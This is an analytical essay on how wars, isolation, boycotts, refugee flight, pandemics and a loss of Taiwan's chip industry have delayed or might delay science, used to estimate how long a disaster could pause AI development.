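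Isolation kept Chinese scientists out of foreign journals, but it also prevented them from emigrating. Russian scientists could find money and colleagues abroad because the borders were open, but many of the best ones left. Isolation seems to have only harmed Iranian science, since thousands of academics got out anyway and those who remained had trouble working with anyone abroad.

State policy seems to best explain when science recovered. Chinese papers multiplied as soon as the government changed its policy, and Iran's boom followed the government's expansion of universities. Russia is a partial exception, because extra money did little for six years, until the government also set a target for papers. Three countries are limited evidence, especially because governments tend to spend more on science when they can afford it, and high oil prices helped both Russia and Iran in the 2000s.

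A disaster could affect AI in a similar way. The companies that build frontier models depend more on investors than on the state, and investors can withdraw as suddenly as the Soviet budget disappeared. A government might also ban AI development after a catastrophe that people blamed on AI. Either could hold back AI development for years after the power stations and data centres were running again. But as with a war, a ban or a funding collapse would barely delay the frontier if it hit only one country.

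## When science in some countries is wrecked, does world science slow down?

The world wars wrecked science in several countries, but seem to have delayed world science by only a few years. The number of papers published worldwide fell in both wars and then returned to roughly its earlier path. Scientists in less damaged countries kept working, refugees carried their knowledge abroad, and the United States spent far more on research than before. But after 1914, isolation harmed scientists who had relied heavily on research from enemy countries. They fell well behind other scientists and had not caught up by 1930.

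### The world wars in the publication record

Bornmann and Mutz (2014), in *Growth rates of modern science*, took 756 million references from papers published between 1980 and 2012 and sorted them by the year of the work cited. The counts dip in both world wars. An earlier analysis by van Raan, which they quote, found that science recovered after each war to about the level expected from the pre-war trend. Griffith was baffled by the same pattern in a far smaller set of data. But these counts include only work that scientists still cited decades later, so they are a poor measure of routine research.

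Whether science returned to trend also depends on which trend is used. Price found that science in the 1920s and early 1930s was above its pre-1914 trend, but this excess almost disappeared in van Raan's data. Bornmann and Mutz fitted a line that turns sharply upwards between the wars, which makes the Second World War a temporary low point in a period of fast growth.

*Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020), a later study with the same title, used running totals of publications from four databases. The world total grew 3.78% a year between 1881 and 1952, and 5.08% a year after that. The wars can't fully explain the slower growth, because the slower period began in 1881, 33 years before the First World War. Treating the Second World War as a separate period barely improved the fit of the model for all publications. In the physical and technical sciences, however,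 growth slowed noticeably between 1936 and 1943.

Short setbacks are hard to see in running totals. If the world's yearly output had halved for six years, the total would have ended up only about 10% below its old path. Britain's figures give a better idea of the wartime setback's size. Its total grew 2.62% a year from 1940 to 1948, compared with 3.70% from the 1840s to the 1920s. If 3.70% was still the normal rate, Britain's yearly output dropped by more than a quarter, and by 1948 its total was a little over two years behind, similar to the three-year gap that Price found in one branch of mathematics. The total then grew 6.80% a year and caught up with its old path by about 1951. The lag would be longer if British science had been growing faster than 3.70% in the 1930s.

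*Time series-based bibliometric analysis of the dynamics of scientific production* (Monroy and Diaz, 2018) compares yearly scientific output in the twelve countries that published most in 2015. It finds that the Second World War caused the only large worldwide fall since 1930. Output fell most in Germany, Japan and Italy, and less in Britain, Canada and the United States. Germany ranked second to the United States before the war, but its output started to fall in 1931. Britain overtook it, and Germany never regained second place.

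These databases are not entirely reliable. Monroy and Diaz also found that Spain's output rose by 670% between 1972 and 1974, mostly because of medical papers, and that many other countries had smaller jumps in the same two years. They could not explain these jumps. A change in the database's coverage seems more likely than a nearly eightfold increase in Spanish research, and similar changes could distort the recovery dates for earlier decades.

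Patents are harder to add up across countries, because each patent office keeps its own count and inventors often patent the same thing in several places. In the United States, applications fell from about 64,000 in 1939 to about 45,000 in 1943 and passed their 1939 level in 1945. Patents granted kept falling until 1947, when they were less than half the 1939 figure, and recovered in 1950. Applications are the better guide to when inventors were working, since the U.S. office took years to process them.

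Neither war stopped the long-run growth of science. *The Scientization of Science 1900–2020* (Baker, Powell and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of papers still rises significantly every year, although Price had predicted that growth would eventually level off.

### The scientific boycott after the First World War

The First World War divided scientists into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies and kept them out of most international conferences. They officially ended the boycott in 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) used this split to estimate how much scientists depend on new research from abroad.

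Scientists lost much of their contact with colleagues abroad during the First World War. Harvard's librarians stamped every journal issue with its arrival date, and the stamps show that a German journal of analytical chemistry took about 26 days to arrive before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and about 100 days in the early 1920s. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

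Iaria and colleagues then looked at the references in about 35,000 papers from leading journals. The share citing recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to the share citing research from the author's own country. Papers from neutral countries showed no such fall. It is more likely that scientists did not know about the newer enemy work than that they refused to cite it out of spite, because citations to enemy research from before the war did not fall in the same way.

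The economists tested whether this made scientists less productive by comparing fields that had relied heavily on enemy research with fields that had relied on it less. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to frontier research (the 1% of papers that later scientists cited most) were to work from the enemy camp, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. If losing contact did harm, biochemists should have fallen behind biologists after 1914. The full comparison covers 8,734 scientists in many countries who held university posts by 1914.

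| Measure | Estimated effect on a field like American biochemistry, compared with one like American biology |
|---|---|
| Papers in leading journals | about a third fewer |
| Papers that led to a Nobel Prize nomination | yearly chance down by 0.001, about equal to the whole pre-war chance |
| New scientific words in paper titles | 0.07 standard deviations fewer |
| Use of those new words in later US patents | 0.05 standard deviations less |

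The economists used the last measure to trace science into technology at a time when patents rarely cited papers. "Magnetron", for example, first appeared in the title of a paper in these journals in 1923 and then more than 9,500 times in patents. They counted how often each new title word appeared in patents granted 15 to 30 years after the paper.

Iaria and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that isolation effectively wiped out the chance of prize-level work in the most exposed fields. The loss and the pre-war chance both round to about 0.001, so the loss could be as small as a third of that chance. The sample also had only 234 nominees, too few for a precise estimate.

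The evidence for a loss of ordinary papers is more convincing. The loss persisted when the economists left out chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas, and they found no sign that the exposed scientists had died in greater numbers. By 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before the war, but relative output in the exposed fields had still not recovered in 1930. The loss was largest among the most productive scientists, perhaps because they had made the most use of new research.

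These estimates compare some scientists with others, so they do not show how far the whole frontier fell back. Physicists in Germany and neighbouring countries developed quantum mechanics in the mid-1920s, just as the boycott was ending. Germany had many leading physicists of its own, and contact with neutral countries continued. For example, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr gave a series of lectures in Göttingen in 1922. Isolation seems to do less damage where one side has enough good researchers to keep going alone.

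Isolated scientists can sometimes catch up after regaining contact with the rest of the world. *Science after Communism* (Chan, Larivière and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,187 East German scientists and engineers and found that they converged with their West German peers after 1990 in papers, citations and journal quality. The sample includes only people who published both before 1990 and after 1995, so it leaves out those whose careers ended with reunification.

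A war that split AI researchers into hostile camps could slow them down even if it damaged no laboratories. The effect might be smaller than in 1914, since leading AI companies already keep much of their best work secret. Alignment researchers outside those companies could be slowed more, because many of them need access to models built by others.

### Why studies of refugee scientists disagree

When scientists flee their country, the world may not lose their work. The economists Moser, Voena and Waldinger compared American patents in the fields of Jewish chemists who fled Nazi Germany with those in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the refugees' fields. This was mainly because the refugees attracted new people to their fields. Established inventors did not become much more productive.

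Borjas and Doran, by contrast, found that when Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States after 1992, American mathematicians who worked on the same topics began to publish less, and some moved to less prestigious universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for this decline, but there was little sign that American mathematics as a whole had grown.

Chan and colleagues give an explanation from Borjas and Doran's later work. A newcomer brings ideas that help other researchers, but also competes with them for jobs, funding, journal space and attention. Competition among mathematicians was severe in the 1990s because universities had a limited number of posts, while American chemical firms were expanding in the decades after 1933 and there is no fixed number of patents for inventors to compete over. The two studies also measured different things, and a field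 can produce more patents even if its existing inventors produce no more than before.

The same two forces appear when a leading scientist dies. Research cited by Chan and colleagues found that the scientist's collaborators publish less afterwards, while people who had never worked with the scientist publish more. Waldinger found little harm to the German scientists who kept their posts after the dismissals, perhaps because they faced less competition even though they had lost brilliant colleagues.

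Measuring the effect on world science would require subtracting Germany's losses from America's gains, which neither refugee study does. Some of the extra American patents may have covered inventions that the chemists would have made in Germany had they stayed. Similarly, a mathematician's move from Moscow to Boston adds nothing to the world total if the papers would have been the same. But many of these people could not have continued their work at home, so moving probably prevented a larger loss.

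Knowledge can also move without the people who produced it. After the First World War, the United States let American firms use German-owned patents. Iaria and colleagues cite research by Moser and Voena showing that this led American inventors in the affected fields to patent more in the 1930s.

### American research during the Second World War

The Second World War advanced science and technology in some fields. The American government's Office of Scientific Research and Development spent about half a billion dollars on military and medical research, including work on radar and the mass production of penicillin. The economists Gross and Sampat traced the inventions it funded between 1940 and 1945. Places that received a lot of this money became centres of high technology, with more patents and new firms than other places until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted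 towards the technologies the agency had supported.

A shift in the direction of research does not necessarily speed up progress overall. Physicists who built radar during the war were not doing the research they had planned, and some of the growing centres probably drew inventors away from other regions. Still, radar and penicillin advanced much faster than they would have in peacetime, and radar engineers could use microwave techniques in other fields after the war.

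The wartime fall in publications overstates the fall in research. Bornmann and colleagues point out that much work continued in secret, possibly with more energy than before, and may have led to discoveries after the war. Radar research, for example, had its busiest years during the war, but a count of papers could make those years look like a pause.

AI already has military uses, so a major war might lead governments to spend more on it. The war would then cause an involuntary pause only if its damage outweighed the extra spending. A pause in published AI research would be especially poor evidence that capabilities research had stopped.

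### Ukraine and Russia since 2022

The war in Ukraine is the best current test of how a modern war affects science. By 2022, Ukraine's spending on research and development had fallen by 38.5% and the war had displaced about 12% of its scholars, according to figures quoted in *Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026). Ding used OpenAlex, an open database of research, to track scholars in Ukraine and Russia from 2000 to 2023 through the institutions listed on their papers.

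| | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Publications in the data | 272,924 | 1,533,758 |
| Scholars who left permanently and published abroad in 2023 | over 1,600 | over 5,500 |
| Fall in the number of scholars active at home, 2021–2023 | 13,000 | over 60,000 |
| Estimated immediate jump in departures in 2022 | 1,120 | 3,294 |
| Estimated further rise in departures for each year from 2022 | 2,909 | 2,929 |

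The last two rows come from an interrupted time series. This method fits a line to the years before an event and tests whether the level or slope of the line changes afterwards. Ding allowed for a change in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea, and another in 2022:

departures = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × year + *b*₂ × (1 from 2014) + *b*₃ × (years since 2013) + *b*₄ × (1 from 2022) + *b*₅ × (years since 2021)

Here *b*₄ is the immediate jump in 2022 and *b*₅ is the extra rise for each year after 2021. In both countries, Ding found no clear jump in departures in 2014, but a faster rise in the following years and then a large jump in 2022.

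The estimates for 2022 are not reliable. Only two years of data follow the invasion, too few to tell a sudden jump from a new trend. The estimates also imply about 6,900 departures from Ukraine in 2023 above the earlier trend (1,120 plus twice 2,909), whereas Ding's simple counts show just over 1,600 in total. The counts are easier to believe, although they may be too low. Under Ding's written definition, departed scholars are those who have published only from foreign institutions since 2014. Applied strictly, that would exclude someone who published from Kyiv in 2019 and fled in 2022.

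Activity at home fell by much more than the number of recorded departures. Many Ukrainian scholars probably stayed in the country but stopped publishing, at least for a while. Some were fighting, and others had lost their laboratories or the time to use them. Russia's decline is harder to interpret because most of its universities were far from the fighting. Sanctions made equipment and foreign partners harder to find. Part of the apparent fall in both countries could also be due to records being added to the database late.

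The war has also changed what scientists study. Ukrainian scientists who left published more on particle physics, a field in which large international teams share machines. Those who stayed turned to economic recovery, education and agriculture. Medical research suffered in both groups, probably because doctors who move lose their patients and equipment, while those who stay have more urgent work.

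It is too early to say how long recovery will take. Ding's data stop less than two years after the full invasion. In the Ukrainian count mentioned earlier, Russia's output had not recovered by 2024. Meanwhile, Ukrainian scientists have been replacing their old partners. Russia had been the main foreign partner of Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences, but it has fallen to ninth place since 2022, according to research Ding cites.

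Whatever happens to science in Russia and Ukraine, the effect on the world's total output of papers will be small. Russia produced about 2% of the world's papers in 2011, and Ukraine far fewer. If together they produced 3% and permanently lost half their output, the world would lose 1.5%. At the post-war growth rate of about 5% a year, scientists elsewhere would make that up in about four months.

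### When does a war delay the frontier?

The same calculation works for larger disasters. If the affected countries do a share *s* of the world's frontier work and lose a fraction *d* of their output, world output falls to 1 − *s* × *d* of its old level. Using this fraction as *f* in the earlier formula for level recovery gives the delay if growth then continues at its old rate.

| Share of frontier work in the affected countries | Delay if they lose half their output and growth is 5% a year |
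|---|---|
| 3% | 4 months |
| 30% | 3 years |
| 60% | 7 years |
| 100% | 14 years |

These figures are rough. The delay would be shorter if other countries took up the lost work or if output rebounded, as it did after both world wars. It would be longer if scientists in undamaged countries depended on researchers who had stopped working, as American biochemists depended on Germany.

The dismissals of 1933 mainly changed which country led world science. Germany lost its lead, but many of the best scientists could move to a rich country where universities and firms were ready to employ them, and most of what they needed for their work was knowledge they already had. The Second World War disrupted far more of the world's science at once, and world scientific output fell, but the United States still had its laboratories and the money to expand them.

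A war that hit only one of the leading AI countries would probably also do little more than change who leads. A war between the United States and China could do much more damage to the frontier, because most leading developers are there. Researchers could flee to a third country, but they could not take their data centres, and no third country has enough computing power to replace what the two would lose.

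Even then, the delay might be shorter than in the table, because AI has been growing much faster than science as a whole. If AI output doubled every year, losing half of it would set the field back one year instead of fourteen. That holds only if growth returned to its old rate right after the war, which would require developers to obtain new chips as quickly as before.

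## Have pandemics set science back for years?

Neither the influenza of 1918 nor COVID-19 seems to have set world science back by more than a year or so. American patenting rebounded just as influenza deaths were peaking. Scientists published an unusually large number of papers in 2021, although output in most Western countries then fell. The Black Death killed a much larger share of the population and may have harmed English education for decades, but the evidence for that harm is thin. Pandemics kill people but leave equipment intact, so the setback to science depends mostly on how many people die.

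### The Black Death

Plague spread across Europe between 1347 and 1353. Historians used to think it killed about a third of the population. According to Brewminate's *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, credible death rates range from a quarter to three quarters, and half is now a defensible figure for Europe as a whole. The population might have recovered from a single outbreak in a generation or two, but plague returned in 1361 and many times after that. England did not regain its earlier population until the seventeenth century.

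There are no counts of papers or patents from the fourteenth century, so historians judge the state of learning from colleges, schools and books. *The Black Death* (2017), a reference work for schools, reports that Oxford and Cambridge gained six colleges in the two decades after the plague, to help replace dead clergy, but six are hard to identify. Cambridge gained Trinity Hall in 1350 and Corpus Christi in 1352, then no others for more than eighty years. None of Oxford's surviving colleges dates from between about 1341 and 1379. The number of new colleges may depend more on rich donors than on the state of scholarship, since most students did not live in colleges.

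The same work credits the plague with new universities in Prague, Florence and Vienna. Prague is a poor example, because Charles IV founded its university in April 1348, before the plague had spread through Bohemia.

Schools may have suffered for longer than universities. Cambridge's next college, God's House, opened around 1439 to train grammar-school teachers, because a shortage of them had closed scores of schools. If the plague caused that shortage, the damage lasted ninety years, but other events during that time could also have caused it.

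*The Effect of the Black Death on English Higher Education* (Courtenay, 1980) challenged the older assumption that scholars died at the same rate as everyone else. Oxford did lose Thomas Bradwardine, who had helped found the mathematical study of motion there. Its work in that field faded after the middle of the 14th century, but Nicole Oresme took the subject further in Paris in the 1350s. According to the historian Guy Lytle, quoted in *St Scholastica Day riot*, the plague's effect on Oxford University "remains an open question".

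Book production seems to have kept growing. The economic historians Buringh and van Zanden estimated that western Europe produced about 1.8 million manuscript books in the thirteenth century, 2.7 million in the fourteenth and 5 million in the fifteenth. But totals for whole centuries could easily hide a slump of twenty or thirty years.

The evidence on skilled trades is mostly anecdotal. Siena stopped work on a huge extension to its cathedral in 1348 and never finished it, though the building also had structural faults. In Padua, Giovanni de' Dondi spent the sixteen years after 1348 building one of the most complicated clocks yet made, so at least some advanced craft skills survived.

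Labour became scarce after the Black Death, and English labourers' real wages roughly doubled by the fifteenth century. Landowners responded by turning fields over to sheep, which needed far fewer workers than grain. The historian David Herlihy argued that expensive labour also encouraged labour-saving inventions such as the printing press. That is possible, but Gutenberg began printing only about a century after the plague arrived, and the growing demand for books would have made a press worthwhile anyway.

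The plague probably set English schooling back by some decades. Nobody knows how large the loss was for science and technology in Europe as a whole, or how long it lasted.

### Influenza and American patents in 1918

The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 50 million people, nearly 3% of the world's population, including about 675,000 in the United States. Many American cities closed schools, banned public gatherings and isolated the sick. *Lockdowns and Innovation* (Berkes, Deschênes and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these restrictions harmed invention in 50 large cities.

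The restrictions lasted between 28 and 170 days in total, counting each type separately. The economists compared cities that had more than 90 days of restrictions, just over a third of the sample, with the rest. They dated each patent by the month the inventor applied for it. Their data run from 1910 to 1926.

The method, called difference-in-differences, measures how much the gap between two groups changes after an event. In simplified form, the equation is:

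log(expected patents per head) = city's usual level for that calendar month + national level that month + regional level that year + *β* × (1 for long-restriction cities from September 1918, otherwise 0)

Here *β* is the effect on patenting of long restrictions instead of short ones. The best estimate is that cities with long restrictions patented 7.4% more, with a plausible range of 1.7% to 13.1%. An average city produced 27 patents a month, so this would be about two more a month. Patenting did not clearly differ while the influenza was spreading, and most of the gain came after April 1919.

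Berkes and colleagues suggest that longer restrictions reduced uncertainty and kept businesses and research teams intact. Patents with several inventors rose by about 20%, compared with 6% for patents with one, which fits this explanation and is some evidence that the restrictions did not stop inventors from working together. However, the most common restriction was closing schools, which would have done little to keep engineers apart, and people in cities with shorter restrictions may have avoided each other voluntarily.

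The study cannot show how influenza affected invention, because the disease struck all 50 cities. National patenting is more informative, but the war affected it too. Patenting peaked in early 1917, fell after the United States entered the war, and rebounded sharply around October and November 1918. Influenza deaths peaked in those same weeks, and the armistice came on 11 November. Any harm from influenza must have been smaller than the boost from the end of the war, and could have been close to zero. The patent office's annual reports for 1918 and 1919 show no sign that the pandemic affected the number of applications.

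The evidence on scientific papers is even harder to interpret because the wartime dip in yearly counts began four years before the influenza. The world's output of papers later returned to roughly its earlier path, so any influenza effect that lasted many years would have to be too small to notice in those figures.

### Lost time and missing projects during COVID-19

COVID-19 closed laboratories around the world in the spring of 2020. That April, Myers, Tham and colleagues surveyed 4,535 senior researchers in the United States and Europe for *Unequal effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientists*. The researchers' average working week had dropped from 61 hours to 54, and their research time by 24%.

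Chemists, biochemists and others who depend on laboratories lost 30–40% of their research time, while mathematicians, computer scientists and economists lost much less. Having a child aged five or younger was associated with a further 17% loss. Only 1.6% of the scientists contacted replied, and those who were hit hardest may have been more likely to reply.

Working hours had mostly recovered by January 2021. *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2021) repeated the survey that month and found that hours were only about 4% below normal. But 27% of scientists had started no new project in 2020, compared with 9% in 2019. About a third of the scientists surveyed had worked on COVID-19, and they reported almost no change in their output. The table shows the results for those who had not.

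| Scientists who did not work on COVID-19 | Change from before the pandemic |
|---|---|
| Working time | −5% |
| Papers published in 2020 | −9% |
| Papers submitted in 2020 | −15% |
| New projects in 2020 | −36% |

Losses were larger at earlier stages of research. New projects fell by about the same proportion in nearly every field, even in those that don't need laboratories. Gao and colleagues therefore think the cause was something all scientists shared, such as having fewer chances to meet people and pick up ideas.

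These figures allow a rough estimate of the delay. If two-thirds of scientists started 36% fewer projects and the rest started as many as usual, science lost about a quarter of a year's new projects, or three months of work. If 2021 was just as bad, the delay was six months. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Cancer Researchers in 2020* reports that researchers at one large British cancer institute expected their own advances to come six months late. They expected major advances for patients to come nearly a year and a half late, because each project depends on results from others.

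Some work sped up during the COVID-19 pandemic. Regulators authorised the first messenger RNA vaccines for COVID-19 in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. *The geopolitics of knowledge* (Vorobeva, Lenormand and colleagues, 2026) found that the pandemic abruptly changed what scientists studied in many countries at once. AI research continued too. In November 2020 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which could predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments.

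### Why publications rose before they fell

A scientist may spend a year or two on a project before submitting a paper, and reviewers and editors then take months more. Whitaker, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing*, measured part of this lag using preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal accepts them. Among preprints from 2019 that later appeared in a journal, the average wait was 195 days.

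Suppose a project takes two years and publication takes another six months. A project that would have started in June 2020 would have produced a paper in December 2022. Papers published in 2020 came from projects that began in 2018 or earlier, so we can learn almost nothing from them about how many projects the pandemic prevented. A setback can take two or three years to show up in publication counts.

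Publications can even rise at first, because scientists who can't run experiments have time to write up old ones. Submissions to the microbiology journal *mBio* were 23.4% higher in the six months after March 2020 than in the six months before, according to *Estimating the productivity cost of administrative duties and work-related engagements*.

*The long shadow of COVID-19* (Rousseau, Garcia-Zorita and Sanz-Casado, 2025) covers fourteen highly productive countries in three databases. Research output peaked in 2021, then fell in 2022 and 2023 in Japan, Brazil and most Western countries, as one would expect if a stockpile of finished work were running out. Output from China and India kept growing. The decline remained after the researchers excluded the life sciences and medicine, so a fall in papers about COVID-19 can't be the whole explanation. The researchers say they cannot fully explain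 it.

*Surprising Resilience of Science During a Global Pandemic* (Ahrabian, Rusti and colleagues, 2024) examined over 25 million papers from the 1,000 institutions that publish the most. It predicted each year's output by extending the linear trend of the previous ten years. Output was well above the prediction early in the pandemic and had returned to it by the end of 2022. The study ends there, just when a shortage of projects started during the pandemic would have begun to reduce output, and it warns that the harm may have come later.

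### Did the loss last?

The databases disagree about whether world output fell at all after 2021.

| Database | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | 3.06 million | 2.98 million | 2.77 million | no figure |
| Dimensions (journal articles only) | 4.26 million | 4.26 million | no figure | no figure |
| Scopus | no figure | no figure | 3.28 million | 3.5 million |

The Web of Science figures come from Pesquisa FAPESP's *Drop in number of scientific articles published worldwide*, and the Dimensions figures from Whitaker and colleagues. The Scopus figures come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *S&E publications in all fields for the 15 largest producing regions* (2025) and the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). The consultants Pollock and Staines (2024) also found in *Open Access Loses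 Share* that output was still growing in 2023, at a rate falling back towards its long-term trend.

Web of Science probably exaggerates the fall in 2023. That March, its owner stopped indexing about fifty journals, including one of the world's largest, over concerns about quality. This might also explain why Pesquisa FAPESP shows output falling in China and India in 2023, whereas Rousseau and colleagues found growth.

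The United States was still publishing less in 2024 than in 2021, but stockpiled work and papers on COVID-19 had inflated the 2021 total. Papers on the disease made up 4.7% of all publications in September 2021 and 1.9% in July 2024, according to *Massive covidization and subsequent decovidization of the scientific literature*. American output had also been nearly flat for a decade, at 427,000 papers in 2013 and 431,000 in 2023, while Japan's fell by about 10%. Some of the recent weakness in rich countries may therefore have nothing to do with the pandemic.

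However, the recovery in the number of papers published worldwide may be partly illusory. The National Science Board warns that simple counts of papers are made less reliable by AI-generated results and by paper mills, which sell authorship of fraudulent papers. Both have grown since 2020, so the record number of papers in 2024 doesn't prove that scientists did more research than ever.

The best evidence of lasting harm comes from a single field, ecology and evolution. *Immediate and longer-term impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific productivity* (Meirmans, Postma and colleagues, 2025) uses the submission records of 25 journals in the field, covering more than 233,000 manuscripts. Counting submissions avoids much of the publication lag, and relatively few papers in this field are about COVID-19. The researchers used an interrupted time series, the same method Ding applied to scholars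 leaving Ukraine.

Submissions had been growing by about 2% a year before the pandemic. They jumped by about 11% when it began, then fell by about 11% a year until mid-2023, when the data end. These estimates imply that submissions were by then more than a quarter below their old trend. Acceptance rates had returned to about their old level, so the journals were not compensating by accepting weaker papers.

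This large shortfall probably overstates the damage to science. Growth in submissions had already been slowing before 2020, so a straight-line projection overestimates how many papers would have been submitted without the pandemic. Some authors may also have moved to journals outside the sample. Ecologists rely heavily on fieldwork, and a cancelled season can delay research by a whole year. Submissions from China were only mildly affected, while those from the United States and Brazil dropped steeply.

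Western science appears to have lost several months of new work to COVID-19, and more in fields that depend on laboratories or fieldwork. There is no good evidence that the pandemic delayed world science by years. However, few of these data go beyond 2023, and slower effects could still appear, such as the loss of students who gave up on research careers.

### What a far deadlier pandemic would change

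COVID-19 did much less damage than a major war, partly because it left laboratories and computers intact. The World Health Organization estimated that about 15 million more people than normal died in 2020 and 2021, or roughly 0.2% of the world's population, and most of them were past working age. Many scientists could also work from home, which people fleeing a bombed city can seldom do.

A pandemic that killed many working scientists would not have the first of these advantages. If research output falls in proportion to the number of scientists killed and then resumes its earlier growth of 5% a year, the formula for level recovery gives the following delays.

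| Share of scientists killed | Delay |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 weeks |
| 3% | 7 months |
| 10% | 2 years |
| One third | 8 years |
| Half | 14 years |

Output could fall by more than this if the survivors were too ill, frightened or busy to do research. Even in 1918, when fewer than 1% of Americans died of influenza, industrial and coal production dropped. Berkes and colleagues cite research that attributes the economic losses mainly to sickness and death among workers, not to the restrictions. A much deadlier disease could keep people away from power stations and chip factories, whose staff mostly can't work from home. Enough deaths could cause a general collapse.

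Output could also fall by less, because each survivor would have more equipment. After the Black Death, the remaining farmers had more land per person. If a pandemic killed a tenth of AI researchers but left the data centres intact, each survivor could use about 11% more compute. Progress would then slow less wherever it depends more on compute than on people, as long as the electricity stayed on.

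A pandemic like COVID-19 would therefore be unlikely to cause an involuntary pause in AI. Researchers can run experiments in a data centre from home, and computer scientists were among those who lost the least time in 2020. Alignment researchers could also work from home, but their work might suffer more than capabilities research because a young field depends heavily on new projects and collaborators.

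A deadlier pandemic could slow AI for longer, but by making workers scarce it would also give companies a stronger reason to build it. After the Black Death, English landowners who couldn't find farm workers switched to sheep, which need less labor. Employers today might similarly spend more on AI if they couldn't find office workers.

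## How long would chipmaking take to recover from a war?

Estimates of how long chipmaking would take to recover if a war destroyed Taiwan's chip industry range from about 20 months to 15 years. Some estimate how soon another company could make chips as good as Taiwan's, while others estimate how soon the world could replace the lost output. The supply of AI chips could recover sooner than the supply of chips in general, because fabs outside Taiwan could switch from other products to AI chips. AI developers would keep the chips they already had, so their work would slow rather than stop.

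### Who makes AI chips

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, owns no chip factories. It pays other firms, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), to make its processors. Outside China, only Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States make processors anywhere near as advanced as TSMC's.

An AI processor also needs very fast memory beside it. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory, much of it in South Korea. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in one package using a technique called CoWoS, which *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes as particularly important for AI chips. Making a single chip takes four to six months and more than 500 stages, according to Microwave Journal's *Chips, Power and Geopolitics*.

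The fabs in turn depend on toolmakers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Each machine costs about $200 million and fills three cargo planes, according to the forecasting paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023).

In 2026, Bloomberg Economics calculated that losing Taiwan would cut the world's supply of the most advanced processors by 62% and of less advanced ones by 31%, based on capacity in 2024. Taiwan's share of AI chips is higher still. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats Taiwan as the only source of high-end AI chips, which was strictly true until late 2025, when TSMC's first fab in Arizona began making processors for Nvidia. They still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

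Taiwan's fabs also benefit from nearby suppliers. *Silicon Island*, a brief from the think tank CSIS, explains that firms at Hsinchu Science Park lose less production to breakdowns because spare parts and repair staff are close by. A new fab elsewhere would lack this advantage at first.

### Estimates from 20 months to 15 years

Some AI forecasters say other firms would need about 20 months to catch up with TSMC, citing the figure without giving the assumptions behind it. The figure is plausible for chip quality, since TSMC introduces a new generation of chips every two to three years and a rival slightly less than one generation behind might need about 20 months to catch up. But a rival could match TSMC's best chip and still make only a small fraction as many.

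*Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), by the consultancy BCG and the American chip industry's trade association, SIA, instead estimated how long it would take to replace lost production volume. If Taiwan's foundries, the fabs that make chips for other companies, were permanently lost, it estimated that building enough capacity elsewhere to replace them would take at least three years and $350 billion. This estimate seems to assume that the builders could get the machines and trained staff they needed.

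The longest estimates come from ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, a podcast discussion from 2022. One guest, Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association, thought new fabs would take "a few years, at least", and called even that optimistic. If TSMC's engineers were also lost, other engineers would have to relearn much of what TSMC keeps secret, and Breckenfeld thought the new fabs would be at least a decade behind.

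The podcast's written introduction goes further, predicting that world output would fall to its early-2000s level for perhaps 15 years and that replacing Taiwan's chip industry would cost trillions of dollars, several times BCG and SIA's figure. It gives no calculation for either prediction.

World chip sales in the early 2000s were about a quarter of their 2022 value, so returning to that level would mean losing roughly three-quarters of output. Taiwan's share of output is well below that. Bloomberg Economics expects shortages of 65% to 75% outside China, but only in the first year of a war in which China also stops exporting chips and the fighting disrupts shipping. The export halt and the shipping disruption would probably both end long before 15 years had passed.

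| Source | What the world loses | What counts as recovery | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure cited by AI forecasters | TSMC | other firms catch up with TSMC | about 20 months |
| BCG and SIA | Taiwan's foundries, permanently | enough new capacity elsewhere | at least 3 years |
| Breckenfeld, on ChinaTalk | Taiwan's fabs | new fabs open | a few years or more |
| Breckenfeld, on ChinaTalk | Taiwan's fabs and engineers | new fabs match TSMC's skill | at least 10 years |
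| ChinaTalk's introduction | Taiwan's whole chip industry | output rises above early-2000s levels | perhaps 15 years |

The loss of engineers is the best argument for a long recovery. German university departments took far longer to recover from losing scientists than from bombing. But a war probably wouldn't remove all of TSMC's expertise. Hassan Khan, the other guest on ChinaTalk, expected many of the foreign suppliers' staff to leave Taiwan and take their knowledge to fabs elsewhere. TSMC has also trained many engineers in Arizona and Japan since that discussion.

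If China captured the fabs intact, the rest of the world would probably still lose their output, and China might gain little. McCallion (2022) argues in *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* that China could not keep the fabs running, because the United States and its allies could cut off essential machines and materials. An occupying government would also struggle to keep TSMC's engineers.

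### How long fabs have taken to restart

Earthquakes, fires and power cuts give some idea of how quickly a damaged fab can return to production. The table's 1999 figure comes from BCG and SIA, and the others are approximate times based on company announcements.

| Event | Fabs affected | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan earthquake, 1999 | Hsinchu Science Park, mainly through power cuts | 6-day shutdown |
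| Taiwan earthquake, 2024 | TSMC | 3 days |
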